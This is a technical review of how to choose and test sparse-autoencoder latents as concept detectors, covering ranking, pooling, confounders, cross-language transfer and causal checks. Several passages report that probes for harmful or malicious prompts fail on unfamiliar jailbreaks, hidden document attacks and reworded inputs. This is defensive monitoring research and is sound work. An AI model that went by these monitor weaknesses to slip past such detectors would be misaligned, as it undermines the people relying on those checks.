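The scores for all latents after binarisation and the top 20 before it, which Gallifant and colleagues apparently compared, differ by 0.04. The table shows that selection accounts for 0.01 of this difference and binarisation for 0.03, though someone who saw only those two scores might attribute all of it to the ranking.

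The researcher should compute the ranking on the same values the classifier will receive. Tillman and Mossing followed this rule for pooling by always taking the maximum over tokens before selecting latents. For the classifiers in the binarised row, the rule means binarising the values before ranking the latents.

All the classifiers should use the same type of penalty, but the researcher should tune its strength separately for each one, over the same range, because a strength that suits 20 weights may be far too weak for 16,384. If she also tries several pooling rules, she should try all of them with every classifier.

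Any hidden-state baseline should have access to the same tokens as the SAE-based classifiers. Tyagi and Heimersheim did this by applying the same pooling step to both the raw activations and the selected latents. Since simple averages and maximums can work poorly on raw activations, a baseline that learns how to weight the tokens is worth adding.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a useful model for the rest of the design, although it compares two types of SAE and doesn't test a full dictionary. It trains probes on 1, 20 and 100 latents, using either the average over tokens or the last token, and reports accuracy for each combination. It repeats the tests on five SAEs of each type, trained from different random starting points, and includes a control with 20 randomly chosen active latents. It also removes test texts that appear in the training data, which matters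 particularly for a full-dictionary classifier because it has enough weights to memorise individual texts.

To find out why a short list does worse, the researcher can increase N until the list includes the whole dictionary. The two classifiers are then identical, so their scores must match, which is a useful check on the code. If the score reaches the full dictionary's score at N = 200, the other 16,184 latents add nothing that the classifier can use.

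If the gap remains at N = 20, she can train another probe on the 20 latents with the largest weights in the full-dictionary classifier. If it scores much better than the first probe, that would show that the mean difference chose the wrong latents. If both probes score equally badly, 20 latents are probably too few, though there may be a better list that neither method found.

She should report the difference between the classifiers separately for each language, along with how much it varies across training splits. An average lead of 0.02 could come from a small gain in all five languages or from a gain of 0.10 in one and none in the others.

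## Comparing it with probes and directions that need no dictionary

A researcher who only wants to detect a concept doesn't need an SAE and can instead train a probe on the model's activations or use the difference-in-means direction. On the main benchmarks, both methods detect labelled concepts slightly better on average than a few selected latents do. A weak score for selected latents can result from the dictionary, the ranking or the number of latents selected.

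### Adding SAE probes to the available methods

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on their 113 yes-or-no datasets. They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the last-token activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B: logistic regression, logistic regression on the few directions along which activations vary most, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network. They also trained six SAE probes, each a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest mean difference in one of three SAEs, which had about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents.

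The team used a test they call the "quiver of arrows" to measure what a researcher would gain from having SAE probes available. For each dataset, they picked whichever of the five ordinary methods had the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on the test data. They then repeated this with the SAE probes included, and the gain is the change in test AUROC. Choosing by test score instead would overstate how well SAE probes perform, because some of the many probes would score well by luck.

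The change can be negative. Suppose logistic regression has the best validation AUROC of the five, at 0.91, and a test AUROC of 0.92. If an SAE probe scores 0.93 in validation but 0.90 on the test set, the researcher switches to it and test AUROC falls by 0.02.

With up to 1,024 training texts per dataset, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUROC fell slightly. The six extra candidates gave the procedure more chances to pick a probe with a lucky validation score, which Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge may disadvantage SAE probes. But the best SAE probe also scored below the baseline when they compared test scores directly. On Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE of about 128,000 latents, SAE probes again had no significant advantage, although they did clearly better on a few datasets.

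The count of 14 makes the selected latents look worse than they are, because a probe that loses by 0.001 counts the same as a useless one. Across the 46 datasets for which the paper lists individual scores, the mean AUROC is about 0.934 for logistic regression on the last token's activation and 0.919 for 128 latents from an SAE with about 400 latents active at a time. The latents selected by mean difference therefore kept most of what the ordinary probe could detect.

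### Scarce data, unequal classes and wrong labels

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAE probes to help most when the training data were poor. If a few latents match the concept, a probe restricted to them has less noise to fit. They varied the number of training texts from 2 to 1,024, the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and the share of flipped training labels from 0% to 50%.

None of these conditions produced an average gain. With few training texts, the procedure often picked an SAE probe, partly because several methods had perfect validation scores on such small samples and the team broke ties in favour of SAE probes. The team could not use the quiver test for flipped labels, because the validation labels were wrong too, so they compared logistic regression directly with a probe on 128 latents. SAE probes also did worse on texts that differed from the training data, partly because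 some latents did not carry over to those texts.

The result for scarce data is weaker evidence about the dictionary than it seems. With only ten texts, many irrelevant latents will score highly by chance and may outrank an excellent latent for the concept. An SAE that contains such a latent could therefore still do badly.

### How pooling changed the results

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. They took each latent's maximum over all tokens, and their baseline used the maximum of each hidden-state coordinate in the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline works poorly. A concept's direction usually involves many coordinates, whose maxima may come from different tokens.

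They first gave only the SAE probes access to every token. Against a baseline that used the last token, SAE probes had won on 2.2% of datasets. With the maximum over tokens, they won on 19.6%. The team then added a baseline that learns which tokens to use:

score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v),  a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q).

Here x_t is the activation at token t. Training sets the vector q, which determines how much weight each token gets, and the vector v, which detects the concept in those tokens. Once SAE probes and the probes they were compared with could each use either the last token or pooling, SAE probes did better on only 8.7% of datasets.

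These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of the 46 listed datasets, although the text mentions a sample of 60. A few datasets therefore account for the whole change in win rates. The averages changed much less. Taking the maximum raised the SAE probes from 0.919 to about 0.924, and the learned weights raised the baseline from 0.934 to about 0.940.

Results vary more on individual datasets. In classifying whether a place in New York is in Manhattan, the last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.780, the best SAE probe 0.805 and the probe with learned weights 0.872. In classifying whether a question concerns someone's beliefs, the best SAE probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.994, compared with 0.985 for the last-token probe and 0.987 for the probe with learned weights.

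### One latent against a whole direction

AxBench compares latents with the difference-in-means direction. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents and had GPT-4o mini write texts containing each one. The negatives were ordinary responses without the concept. The test set also had harder negatives, which used a related word in another sense, so a text for the concept of financial banks might mention a river bank.

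They tested two layers in each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method scores a text's tokens and combines the scores into one value for the text. These are some of the average AUROCs:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means direction (DiffMean) | 0.942 |
| Linear probe on the hidden state | 0.940 |
| A language model asked to rate the text | 0.929 |
| The latent with the highest AUROC on the training texts (SAE-A) | 0.917 |
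| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 |
| The latent whose description supplied the concept (SAE) | 0.695 |

DiffMean, which subtracts two averages, performed about as well as a linear probe trained on the same 144 texts. The difference between them is not statistically significant.

The score of 0.695 is surprisingly low, given that the concept came from the latent's own description. Wu and colleagues attribute it partly to the descriptions, which were written by a language model and often miss abstract concepts. The SAE-A result supports this explanation, since choosing a different latent from the same dictionary raised the AUROC by 0.222, closing 90% of the gap to DiffMean.

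The remaining gap of 0.025 has at least two possible causes. The dictionary may lack a latent that matches the concept closely, or one latent may be too few, since SAE-A uses a single latent while DiffMean combines thousands of coordinates. AxBench has no result for 20 latents. It also ranks latents by AUROC, so it doesn't measure how well mean-difference selection would have done.

The word-count classifier uses no language model, yet it scored only 0.003 below SAE-A. Word counts alone are therefore enough to detect most of the concepts, so the benchmark is weak evidence about how models represent them.

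Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negatives so that about 1% of the texts were positive, as is common for concepts in ordinary text. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for DiffMean and from 0.77 to 0.28 for the latent chosen by description. That comparison leaves out SAE-A, so it doesn't show whether F1 would have fallen as much for a better-chosen latent.

### Features found by clustering

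Rumbelow ran Exemplar Partitioning, which divides activations into regions by clustering, on AxBench's 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. She used the labels only to choose one region per concept, following the SAE-A rule. The method's average AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.911 for SAE-A, 0.755 for the latent chosen by description, and 0.946 for both DiffMean and the linear probe.

Exemplar Partitioning and SAE-A both keep one feature and choose it in the same way, so the comparison is mostly between their dictionaries. Exemplar Partitioning needed about a thousandth as many tokens to build its dictionary as the SAE did. However, its developer has also reported a score of 0.881 on the same test, which would put the method 0.030 below SAE-A instead of 0.026 above it. Until someone explains why the two reported scores differ, it's unclear which dictionary is better.

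Cornet and colleagues find directions by clustering the differences between activations. They tested these directions on 20 tasks with text, images and sound, again grading each method by its best single direction for each label. They measured error with cross-entropy loss, which is large when a probe is confidently wrong. Their method had the lowest loss of the unsupervised methods on 13 tasks, including 6 of the 11 text tasks. The other methods were independent component analysis, an older way of splitting data into separate sources, and several types of SAE.

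Linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels, had a lower loss than their method on 15 of the 20 tasks. For recognising named entities with Pythia 70M, the losses were 0.074 for discriminant analysis, 0.112 for their method and 0.132 for the best SAE. The best unsupervised method can also be close to chance. Neither the best SAE nor their method found a useful feature for sentiment in film reviews with the model DeBERTa. The losses were 0.684 for the SAE and 0.685 for their method, while guessing at random between two equally common classes gives 0.693.

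### Latents against the hidden state's own coordinates

*SAEBench* provides the comparison that AxBench lacks, because its probing test ranks latents by mean difference and trains probes on the top 1, 2 or 5 for 35 classification tasks. For every SAE, these probes did significantly better than probes on the same number of hidden-state coordinates, which scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, probes on an SAE with about 65,000 latents at that layer had an accuracy of 0.722 with one latent and 0.852 with five.

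An SAE therefore makes short lists more informative, at least compared with the hidden state. The hidden state is an easy baseline to beat, and neurons inside a feed-forward block would be a harder test because they are more likely to align with concepts. The SAE also offers far more candidates, so the best of its 65,000 latents would outperform the best of 2,304 coordinates even if the typical latent were no more informative.

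*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports this concern. It reports results for SAEs in which part of the network, such as the encoder or the decoder, kept its random starting weights during training. With five latents, probes on these SAEs did only 3–8% worse than probes on fully trained ones. A good score after selection is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned the model's concepts.

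The audit of SAEBench found a similar problem using artificial activations, for which the true features are known. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy. Yet the average cosine similarity between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. The probing score was too close to its maximum to separate better dictionaries from worse ones.

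N also affects which SAE looks best. In the audit's comparison of four closely related SAEs, the rankings with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4, so an SAE that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. A version of the test with all 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues was more reliable, but variants of the same design were still hard to separate with it.

Newer types of SAE have not clearly changed the result. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types published between October 2023 and December 2024, using 16 latents from each, and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. Later work such as *AbsTopK* still selects latents by mean difference to evaluate a new design, so any weakness in that ranking also affects judgements about which SAEs are better.

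### Finding the cause of a weak result

If a probe on 20 latents does badly, the SAE may not represent the concept well, the mean difference may have picked the wrong latents, or 20 may be too few. Comparing that probe only with a hidden-state probe can't separate these explanations. Five classifiers, trained on the same texts with the same access to tokens, go much further. The table gives invented AUROCs for three situations:

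| Classifier | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Whole difference-in-means direction | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Probe on all latents | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Probe on the top 20 latents by mean difference | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Probe on the top 20 neurons by mean difference | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

In Case 1, most of the loss appears when the researcher moves from the hidden state to the SAE, before she selects any features. The dictionary is the likely cause, but a probe with 16,384 weights may also have overfitted. She can check by training a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, x̂. Because the decoder is linear, any linear probe on x̂ is equivalent to some linear probe on the latents. If the probe on x̂ scores 0.94, the SAE has kept the information, and the probe on all latents failed to learn the right weights.

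Case 2 has the same score for the top 20 latents, but the cause is different. The latents together represent the concept, so either the ranking is poor or N is too small. Increasing N and trying a second ranking rule would help show which. In Case 3 every classifier does badly, so the labels may be unreliable, or this layer may not represent the concept in a way a linear method can detect.

The row for neurons shows whether a short list works better with dictionary features than with neurons. In Case 1 it does, by 0.05, even though the SAE has lost much of the information. The SAE might still be preferable for finding 20 features to read, but the hidden state is the better choice for a detector.

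The whole direction's score shows how well a concept can be detected from the class averages alone. If it had been 0.70 in Case 1 while the hidden-state probe scored 0.95, the averages would be a poor guide to that concept. There would then be reason to distrust a ranking based on averages too, although latents could behave differently from neurons.

None of the studies discussed so far reports all five on the same tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) came closest to a full diagnosis in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, where they changed the dictionary, N and the ranking rule on a single task. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests from layer 20 activations of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, and the best single latent did worse.

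Training the SAE further on conversations significantly improved the best single latent, so the dictionary was part of the problem. Using five or more latents nearly closed the gap on data like the training set, so N also mattered. A gap remained on requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The ranking rule made little difference, since choosing latents by mean difference or by L1 regression gave similar results.

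### What SAEs offer besides accuracy

Discussing the DeepMind results, Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed that such experiments test how well SAEs represent concepts. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes a substantial advantage on new data. The same may be true on familiar data, because a hidden-state probe learns directly from the chosen label. The SAE latents are computed from the same activations, so they cannot contain information that the activations lack. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small shortfall would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests the SAE has not found the right concepts.

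The main advantage of latents is that a person can interpret them. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that was active on ungrammatical ones. It was also strongly active on some sentences labelled grammatical, such as "He will can go". The team asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and their majority judgement differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent matched the new judgements more often than an ordinary probe did.

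In another case, one latent had an AUROC of about 0.99 on each of three news topics. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was responding to the length of the text. Ranking latents against the topic labels revealed this even though nobody had labelled the texts by length. A near-perfect score from an ordinary probe would not have revealed it.

Ordinary probes can also reveal such problems, but with more work. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences in the grammar dataset. The team ran a probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text to find out what it had learned, and saw that it responded mainly to punctuation. An SAE saves much of this work because many latents already have public descriptions. The latents also divide the evidence into parts that a researcher can examine separately, whereas a linear probe gives one direction.

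An SAE's dictionary can also contain concepts that nobody thought to label. A collection of toxic messages covers only the kinds of toxicity its makers had in mind, and a probe trained on it may miss the rest. Mean-difference selection has the same limitation because it ranks latents using the same labels. To find a missing kind of toxicity, a researcher would have to look at lower-ranked latents, for example those whose descriptions resemble the descriptions of the selected ones.

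Marks sees more value in removing a known but unwanted cue when no labelled data separate it from the intended one. Suppose a classifier for professions has learned to rely on gender because all the doctors in its training data are men. A person can read the latents and remove those for gender without needing examples of female doctors. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well on a task of this kind, so the task was easier than he had thought. Deleting words would not help with a cue that isn't tied to particular words.

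## Testing the selected features on new data

A probe on 20 selected latents may do well on held-out texts and still fail on texts from other sources. The held-out texts usually come from the same collection as the training texts, so a good score doesn't show whether the latents correlate with the concept itself or with something else that happens to separate texts with the concept from texts without it.

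### Why the gap includes more than the concept

Suppose a latent's value depends on whether a text is toxic (1 or 0) and on another property *c*, such as length, topic or source:

F = a · toxic + b · c + noise.

The expected difference between the class averages is then

a + b(c⁺ − c⁻),

where c⁺ and c⁻ are the averages of *c* over the toxic and the harmless texts. A latent with a = 0 has nothing to do with toxicity, but it can still rank highly if b is large and the two classes differ in *c*.

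More texts of the same kind do not solve this. Suppose that 80% of AI-written texts and 40% of human ones end in a full stop, and that a latent equals 10 on texts that end in one and 0 on the rest. Its expected score is 4. With 10 texts per class, the standard error of the difference is 2, so the latent might miss the top 20 by chance. Increasing the sample to 1,000 texts per class reduces the standard error to 0.2, which makes the latent almost certain to be in the top 20.

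SAEs may make this worse by favouring simple cues. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives a mathematical argument for this. Suppose the activations on texts that reason step by step contain a fixed cue along one direction, such as the word "wait", plus a part that varies from text to text. An L1 penalty shrinks each coefficient by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. If the cue has a coefficient of 1 and the penalty subtracts 0.1, 0.9 remains. If the varying part is equally strong but spreads over 400 directions, its typical coefficient is only 0.05. Most of these coefficients become zero, and about 1% of the varying part's squared length survives. The ranking would then find the cue much more easily than the reasoning. The argument is idealised because a real SAE could learn a latent for a common combination of those directions.

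### Selections that followed the wrong cue

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for such cues by reading a description of the best single latent for each dataset. For AI and human texts, the best latent was the punctuation latent mentioned earlier, with an AUROC of 0.82. It would probably do much worse on AI texts that stop mid-sentence.

Another task was to recognise headlines published during the Obama administration. The best latent, described as "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations", had an AUROC of 0.782. Perhaps headlines from those years contained numbers more or less often than others, which would make the latent useful on this dataset even if it had no connection to Obama.

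The description could also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". If a latent's description seems unrelated to the concept, it is worth reading the texts that activate it before discarding it.

Smith and colleagues found a similar problem while building their dataset of harmful requests. The harmful examples came from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of prompts. One of the best latents for separating them seemed to respond to question marks, and only Alpaca contained questions. The team also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before the main experiments. Removing them probably helped the ordinary probe too, since it could have learned the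 same cues.

### A latent that covers only part of the concept

A latent can fail on new data even if it responds to the right concept. The "living room" latent that Kantamneni and colleagues found had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 after they translated the sentences into French. When they had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one.

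This latent detects an English phrase well, and removing confounders from the English data would not have changed that, so only a test in another language could show how narrow the latent was.

The French sentences were one of eight shifted datasets in the study:

- Three tasks about phrases, including "living room" and "social security", had test sentences in another language.
- Three tasks about historical figures had altered names or cartoon characters instead.
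- Two tasks, on grammar and logical entailment, used existing collections of more extreme examples.

The team trained on the original data and tested on 300 shifted examples per task. They compared logistic regression on the raw activations with a single type of SAE probe, which often did worse.

They then tested whether spurious latents were the cause. For three tasks on which the SAE probe did badly, they took the eight latents with the largest mean difference and had OpenAI's o1 model rank them by relevance, using only their descriptions. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for entailment. On the third task, recognising politicians, pruning failed. The main text reports an "increase" of 0.077, but this is probably a mistake for "decrease", because it then concludes that the task needs all eight latents.

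Even where pruning worked, it recovered only a small part of the loss. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the relevant latents themselves did not generalize, and that spurious latents were not the main problem. The evidence comes from only three tasks and depends on the descriptions being accurate. For "living room", the latent that o1 ranked last, one for scientific equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight in French, at 0.648. That is only 0.008 above the "living room" latent, a difference that could easily be chance with 300 sentences.

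### Transfer between languages

Gallifant and colleagues measured transfer between languages on toxic messages, using classifiers on all latents. These are the F1 scores for Gemma 2 9B, with the overlap between the 20 most important latents for English and for each test language:

| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the test language | Overlap | Shared latents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
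| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.237 | 8 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.212 | 7 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.098 | 4 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.061 | 2 |

The overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

The languages that shared more latents with English also lost less F1, but four languages are too few to establish a pattern. The lists also come from logistic regression weights, not the mean difference. A regression can put its weight on different near-duplicate latents in different languages, so mean-difference lists might overlap more.

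Language may not be the main obstacle. When Gallifant and colleagues used English translations of the messages, the score for Chinese was 0.593, almost the same as before. If the English classifier had failed only because its latents did not respond to Chinese words, translation should have raised the score a lot. The Chinese messages may contain other kinds of toxicity, or the people who labelled them may have applied a different standard.

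### Matched pairs and balanced classes

The first check uses pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, such as "You played like an idiot today" and "You played like a champion today". The two sentences have the same topic, length and punctuation, so c⁺ − c⁻ is zero for all three. The researcher can rank latents on such pairs directly. If she has only a few pairs, she can instead check whether each latent on an existing list changes in the expected direction within them, which a latent for full stops would not.

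The pairs can introduce a cue of their own. If a language model rewrites every toxic message as a harmless one, all the harmless texts are machine-written. It is safer to start half of the pairs from harmless messages and rewrite those as toxic.

Smith and colleagues used a related idea to separate harmful intent from harmful words. They took harmful requests and added an instruction that made them harmless, such as asking only how many words the text contained. A latent that responds to words about weapons would still be active on these prompts, even though the user no longer wants anything harmful.

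Probes on raw activations can fail this kind of test badly. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for malicious prompts on the original prompts and on cleaned versions that controlled for surface patterns. In one setting, accuracy fell from 100% to 27.5%. The study concluded that the probes had mostly learned trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions.

If pairs are impractical, the researcher can balance the confounders she knows about. She divides the texts into groups, for example by length and final punctuation, and samples equally from both classes within each group. She can also compute the difference between the class means within each group and average the results. In the full-stop example, the latent is 10 on every text that ends in a full stop and 0 on every other text, in both classes. The difference within each group is therefore zero, and the score falls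 from 4 to 0.

Balancing requires both classes in each group, but when the confounder is the source, a group often contains only one. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied a benchmark for detecting malicious prompts in which 11 of 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign. Any latent that identifies one of those datasets also predicts the label. Such latents were easy to find, since a classifier on SAE latents could identify the source of a prompt with 96.6% accuracy.

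### Reading and editing the examples

The next check is to read the texts on which each selected latent is most active, in both the labelled data and ordinary text. Cases where the latent's activity doesn't match the concept are especially informative. If a toxicity latent is active on harmless messages about football, it may respond to rivalry or slang. If it is inactive on a tenth of the toxic messages, those messages may have something in common.

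Reading texts suggests an explanation of a feature, which the researcher can test by editing texts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* is a good example. It took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text by Cohen's *d*, found the words that most activated each one, and inserted a few of those words into text without any reasoning. This activated 45–90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

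That range includes small effects, since a latent counted if any of several ways of inserting words raised its average by at least 0.2 standard deviations. In the main experiments, 23–66% of the latents showed a large effect, a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

A language model then tested 248 of the remaining latents by looking for counterexamples to the claim that each one represents reasoning. It wrote texts without reasoning that raised a latent's activation above half its previous maximum, and paraphrased reasoning texts until the activation fell to almost zero. None of the 248 latents passed. The test was demanding because the language model had up to ten rounds per latent and could adjust its texts after each one. The results show that a large *d* was a poor reason to call any one of these latents a reasoning latent, though many latents together might still represent reasoning.

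A researcher could also vary how a text is presented, for example by putting the same message in an email, a quotation and a chat log, and check whether the selected latents respond similarly. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied six kinds of change to 1,000 English prompts, including new surrounding context and small edits to punctuation or wording. Each kind shifted some latents in a recurring way, and the pattern held on new variants.

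### Selecting again on resampled data

The researcher can find out which latents are on the list by luck by drawing a new sample of the same size from her training texts, with replacement, and repeating the ranking. She does this 100 times and counts how often each latent reaches the top 20. A latent that appears 98 times is a stable choice, while one that appears 30 times may be on the list because of a few texts. If the data contain several versions of the same text, she should resample those versions as a group.

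Measuring stability this way does not identify confounders. The full-stop latent would appear in nearly every list, because the difference in punctuation is present in nearly every sample. A low count can also be misleading, since two near-duplicate latents may alternate at the bottom of the list, so that each appears in only some of the lists.

Leaving out whole sources is more revealing. Fomin did this for the weights of a logistic regression on SAE latents, and defined a latent's retention as

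r = min_i (w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w),

where w is its weight with all datasets and w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset *i*. A retention near 1 means that no single dataset is essential, and a negative one means that the sign flips when some dataset is missing.

The same formula works for the mean difference if the researcher keeps its sign. Suppose a latent's difference is 4 with all three sources, and 3.8, 4.1 and 0.4 when she leaves out the first, second and third source respectively. Its retention is 0.1, so almost all of the difference depends on the third source.

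Of the 50 latents with the largest weights, 28% had a retention below 0.5 in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma 3 27B. Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the Llama share from 14% to 56%. Six of the 14 Llama latents with retention below 0.5 were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so requiring a clear difference between the classes would not have removed them.

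Removing all 14 latents changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other latents carried the same information. Retention is therefore more useful for deciding which latents to trust in an explanation than for repairing a classifier.

### Holding out a domain or language

The last check is to test the features on a domain or language that wasn't used to select them. Gallifant and colleagues recommend this for future work, for example by training on news and testing on social media. The held-out texts must not influence the ranking, N or the choice of layer. If the researcher changes the list of features after seeing the result, she needs another domain for the final test.

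Fomin shows how much cross-validation can overstate a probe's performance on new datasets. A probe on the raw activations of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation, where every dataset contributed to both training and testing. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out of training. Some of that drop may come from pooling the scores of different classifiers, which need not share a scale. But accuracy also fell by 1 to 25 points on each of the six datasets that had their own test sets.

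The probe on SAE latents did worse than the probe on raw activations, with an AUROC of 0.838 on held-out datasets, but it was more accurate on 9 of the 17 datasets. Most of its deficit in average accuracy came from one large dataset of attacks hidden in documents such as emails, where its accuracy was 26%, compared with 63% for the raw-activation probe. On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe had the higher average accuracy, at 76.2% compared with 68.3%. These probes did not use mean-difference selection, but they show that results on new data can depend heavily on the model and on which domains are tested.

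Smith and colleagues tested probes that used only a few latents, chosen by mean difference. These probes transferred worse than the ordinary probe to new sources of requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks. The team had expected them to transfer better, because a probe with few inputs has fewer ways to learn accidental cues.

Better SAE training may help. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that a new training objective substantially improved results on shifted data, although probes on raw activations still did better.

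Where the researcher reads the activations may matter too. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed each prompt with a short instruction to classify it, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. This improved AUROC on held-out datasets by up to about 4 points. Asking for the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". They tested probes on raw activations, so their results don't show whether latents selected at that position would also transfer better.

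If the selected latents fail on the held-out domain, their class averages there help explain why. A latent that is close to zero on both classes, like the "living room" latent in French, does not cover the new form of the concept. The researcher can look for others that do by adding some texts from that domain and ranking again. A latent that is equally active on both classes probably responds to something that appeared in only one class of the original data, and the researcher should re-examine the matched pairs to find out what it was.

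## Testing whether the selected features change what the model does

A latent can pass every test on new data and still have no effect on what the model writes. Class averages only show when a latent is active. To find out whether it affects the output, a researcher has to remove it (ablation) or amplify it (steering).

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The researchers ranked latents for this task with a statistical method that allows for correlations between latents. Ablating the top latent raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd latent raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. They picked this case as an illustration, so it can't be used to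 estimate how common such cases are.

### Why the data do not determine the effect

The mean difference depends on a latent's encoder direction, which determines when the latent is active. Steering adds the latent's decoder direction to the activation, so its effect depends on that direction and on how later layers process the changed activation.

Suppose two latents always have the same value, but later layers use only the second. Their class averages are identical, so they get the same mean-difference score for every concept, even though changing the first latent doesn't affect the output.

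Guo and colleagues generalize this point. Let H be the activations on a text, and let F(H) be a number computed from the model's output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H) to the activations. If the edit moves the activations in a direction along which they never vary across the observed texts, we cannot learn from those observations how F responds to the edit.

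For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is 3 on every text. The output F could be x₁ or x₁ + 10(x₂ − 3). Both formulas give the same output on every text, so a researcher can't tell them apart using any statistic computed from those texts, including the mean difference. But adding 1 to x₂ changes the output by 0 under the first formula and by 10 under the second. Replacing 10 with −10 would fit the texts equally well, so the data don't determine even the sign of the effect.

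The proof applies whenever the average edit is not a combination of the differences between observed activations. This was nearly always true in the experiments, which grouped prompts by task, answer and length. No group used for evaluation had more than 11 prompts. Eleven activations can differ in at most ten independent directions, and the median share of a steering edit outside those directions was close to 1.

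Larger and more varied collections of text would cover many more directions, so the theorem would rule out less. That would not help the mean difference, which uses only two averages per latent and ignores the rest of the data. If the two latents in the earlier example differed by a little noise, a regression on both might show that only the second one matters, but their class averages would still be almost the same.

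### Estimating the effect with gradients

The researcher has the model itself as well as the texts, so she can compute the gradient ∇F, which gives the change in F per unit change in each coordinate of the activation. The average effect of an edit is then approximately

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)].

Guo and colleagues call α the intervention attribution. It is a first-order estimate, so it assumes the gradient is constant along the whole edit. For an ablation, the edit at each token is minus the latent's value times its decoder direction. If a latent has the value 4 at one token, and moving along its decoder direction there raises F by 0.05 per unit, ablating it should change F by about −0.2. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient needed to calculate this estimate for every latent in the dictionary.

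They compared these estimates with a linear probe's predictions, calculated by multiplying the probe's slope by the size of the edit. For a yes-or-no target, the probe's slope for a feature is a rescaled version of the mean difference, so anyone who reads a mean difference as the size of an effect will make errors similar to the probe's. The errors have three sources.

A slope fitted across texts can differ from the effect of a small change in a latent if the output doesn't vary linearly with that latent. Suppose the output is 0 on texts where the latent is 0, and 1 on texts where it is 10. The fitted slope is 0.1, but small changes from either value may not affect the output.

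Another is that other activations vary with the latent, as in the example of the two identical latents. The probe then attributes the other latent's effect to the edited one.

The third affects ablation but not steering, because steering makes the same edit on every text. Suppose a latent is 4 on one text in four and 0 on the others, and the gradient along its direction is 1 on that text and 0 on the others. Ablating the latent changes F by −1 on average. Multiplying the average edit, −1, by the average gradient, 0.25, gives only −0.25, because averaging them separately doesn't account for the latent being active exactly where the model is sensitive to it.

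They tested the estimates on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE per model and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and subtracting. When they ablated single latents, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91–97% of the cases where the output changed, compared with 17–35% for the probe.

The probe's figures are worse than chance because it uses only the last token. It therefore predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there, and the comparison counts a prediction of zero as wrong. Probes that averaged over tokens mostly avoided this problem, but the sign of their predictions still disagreed with the gradient estimate in 16–54% of cases, depending on the model.

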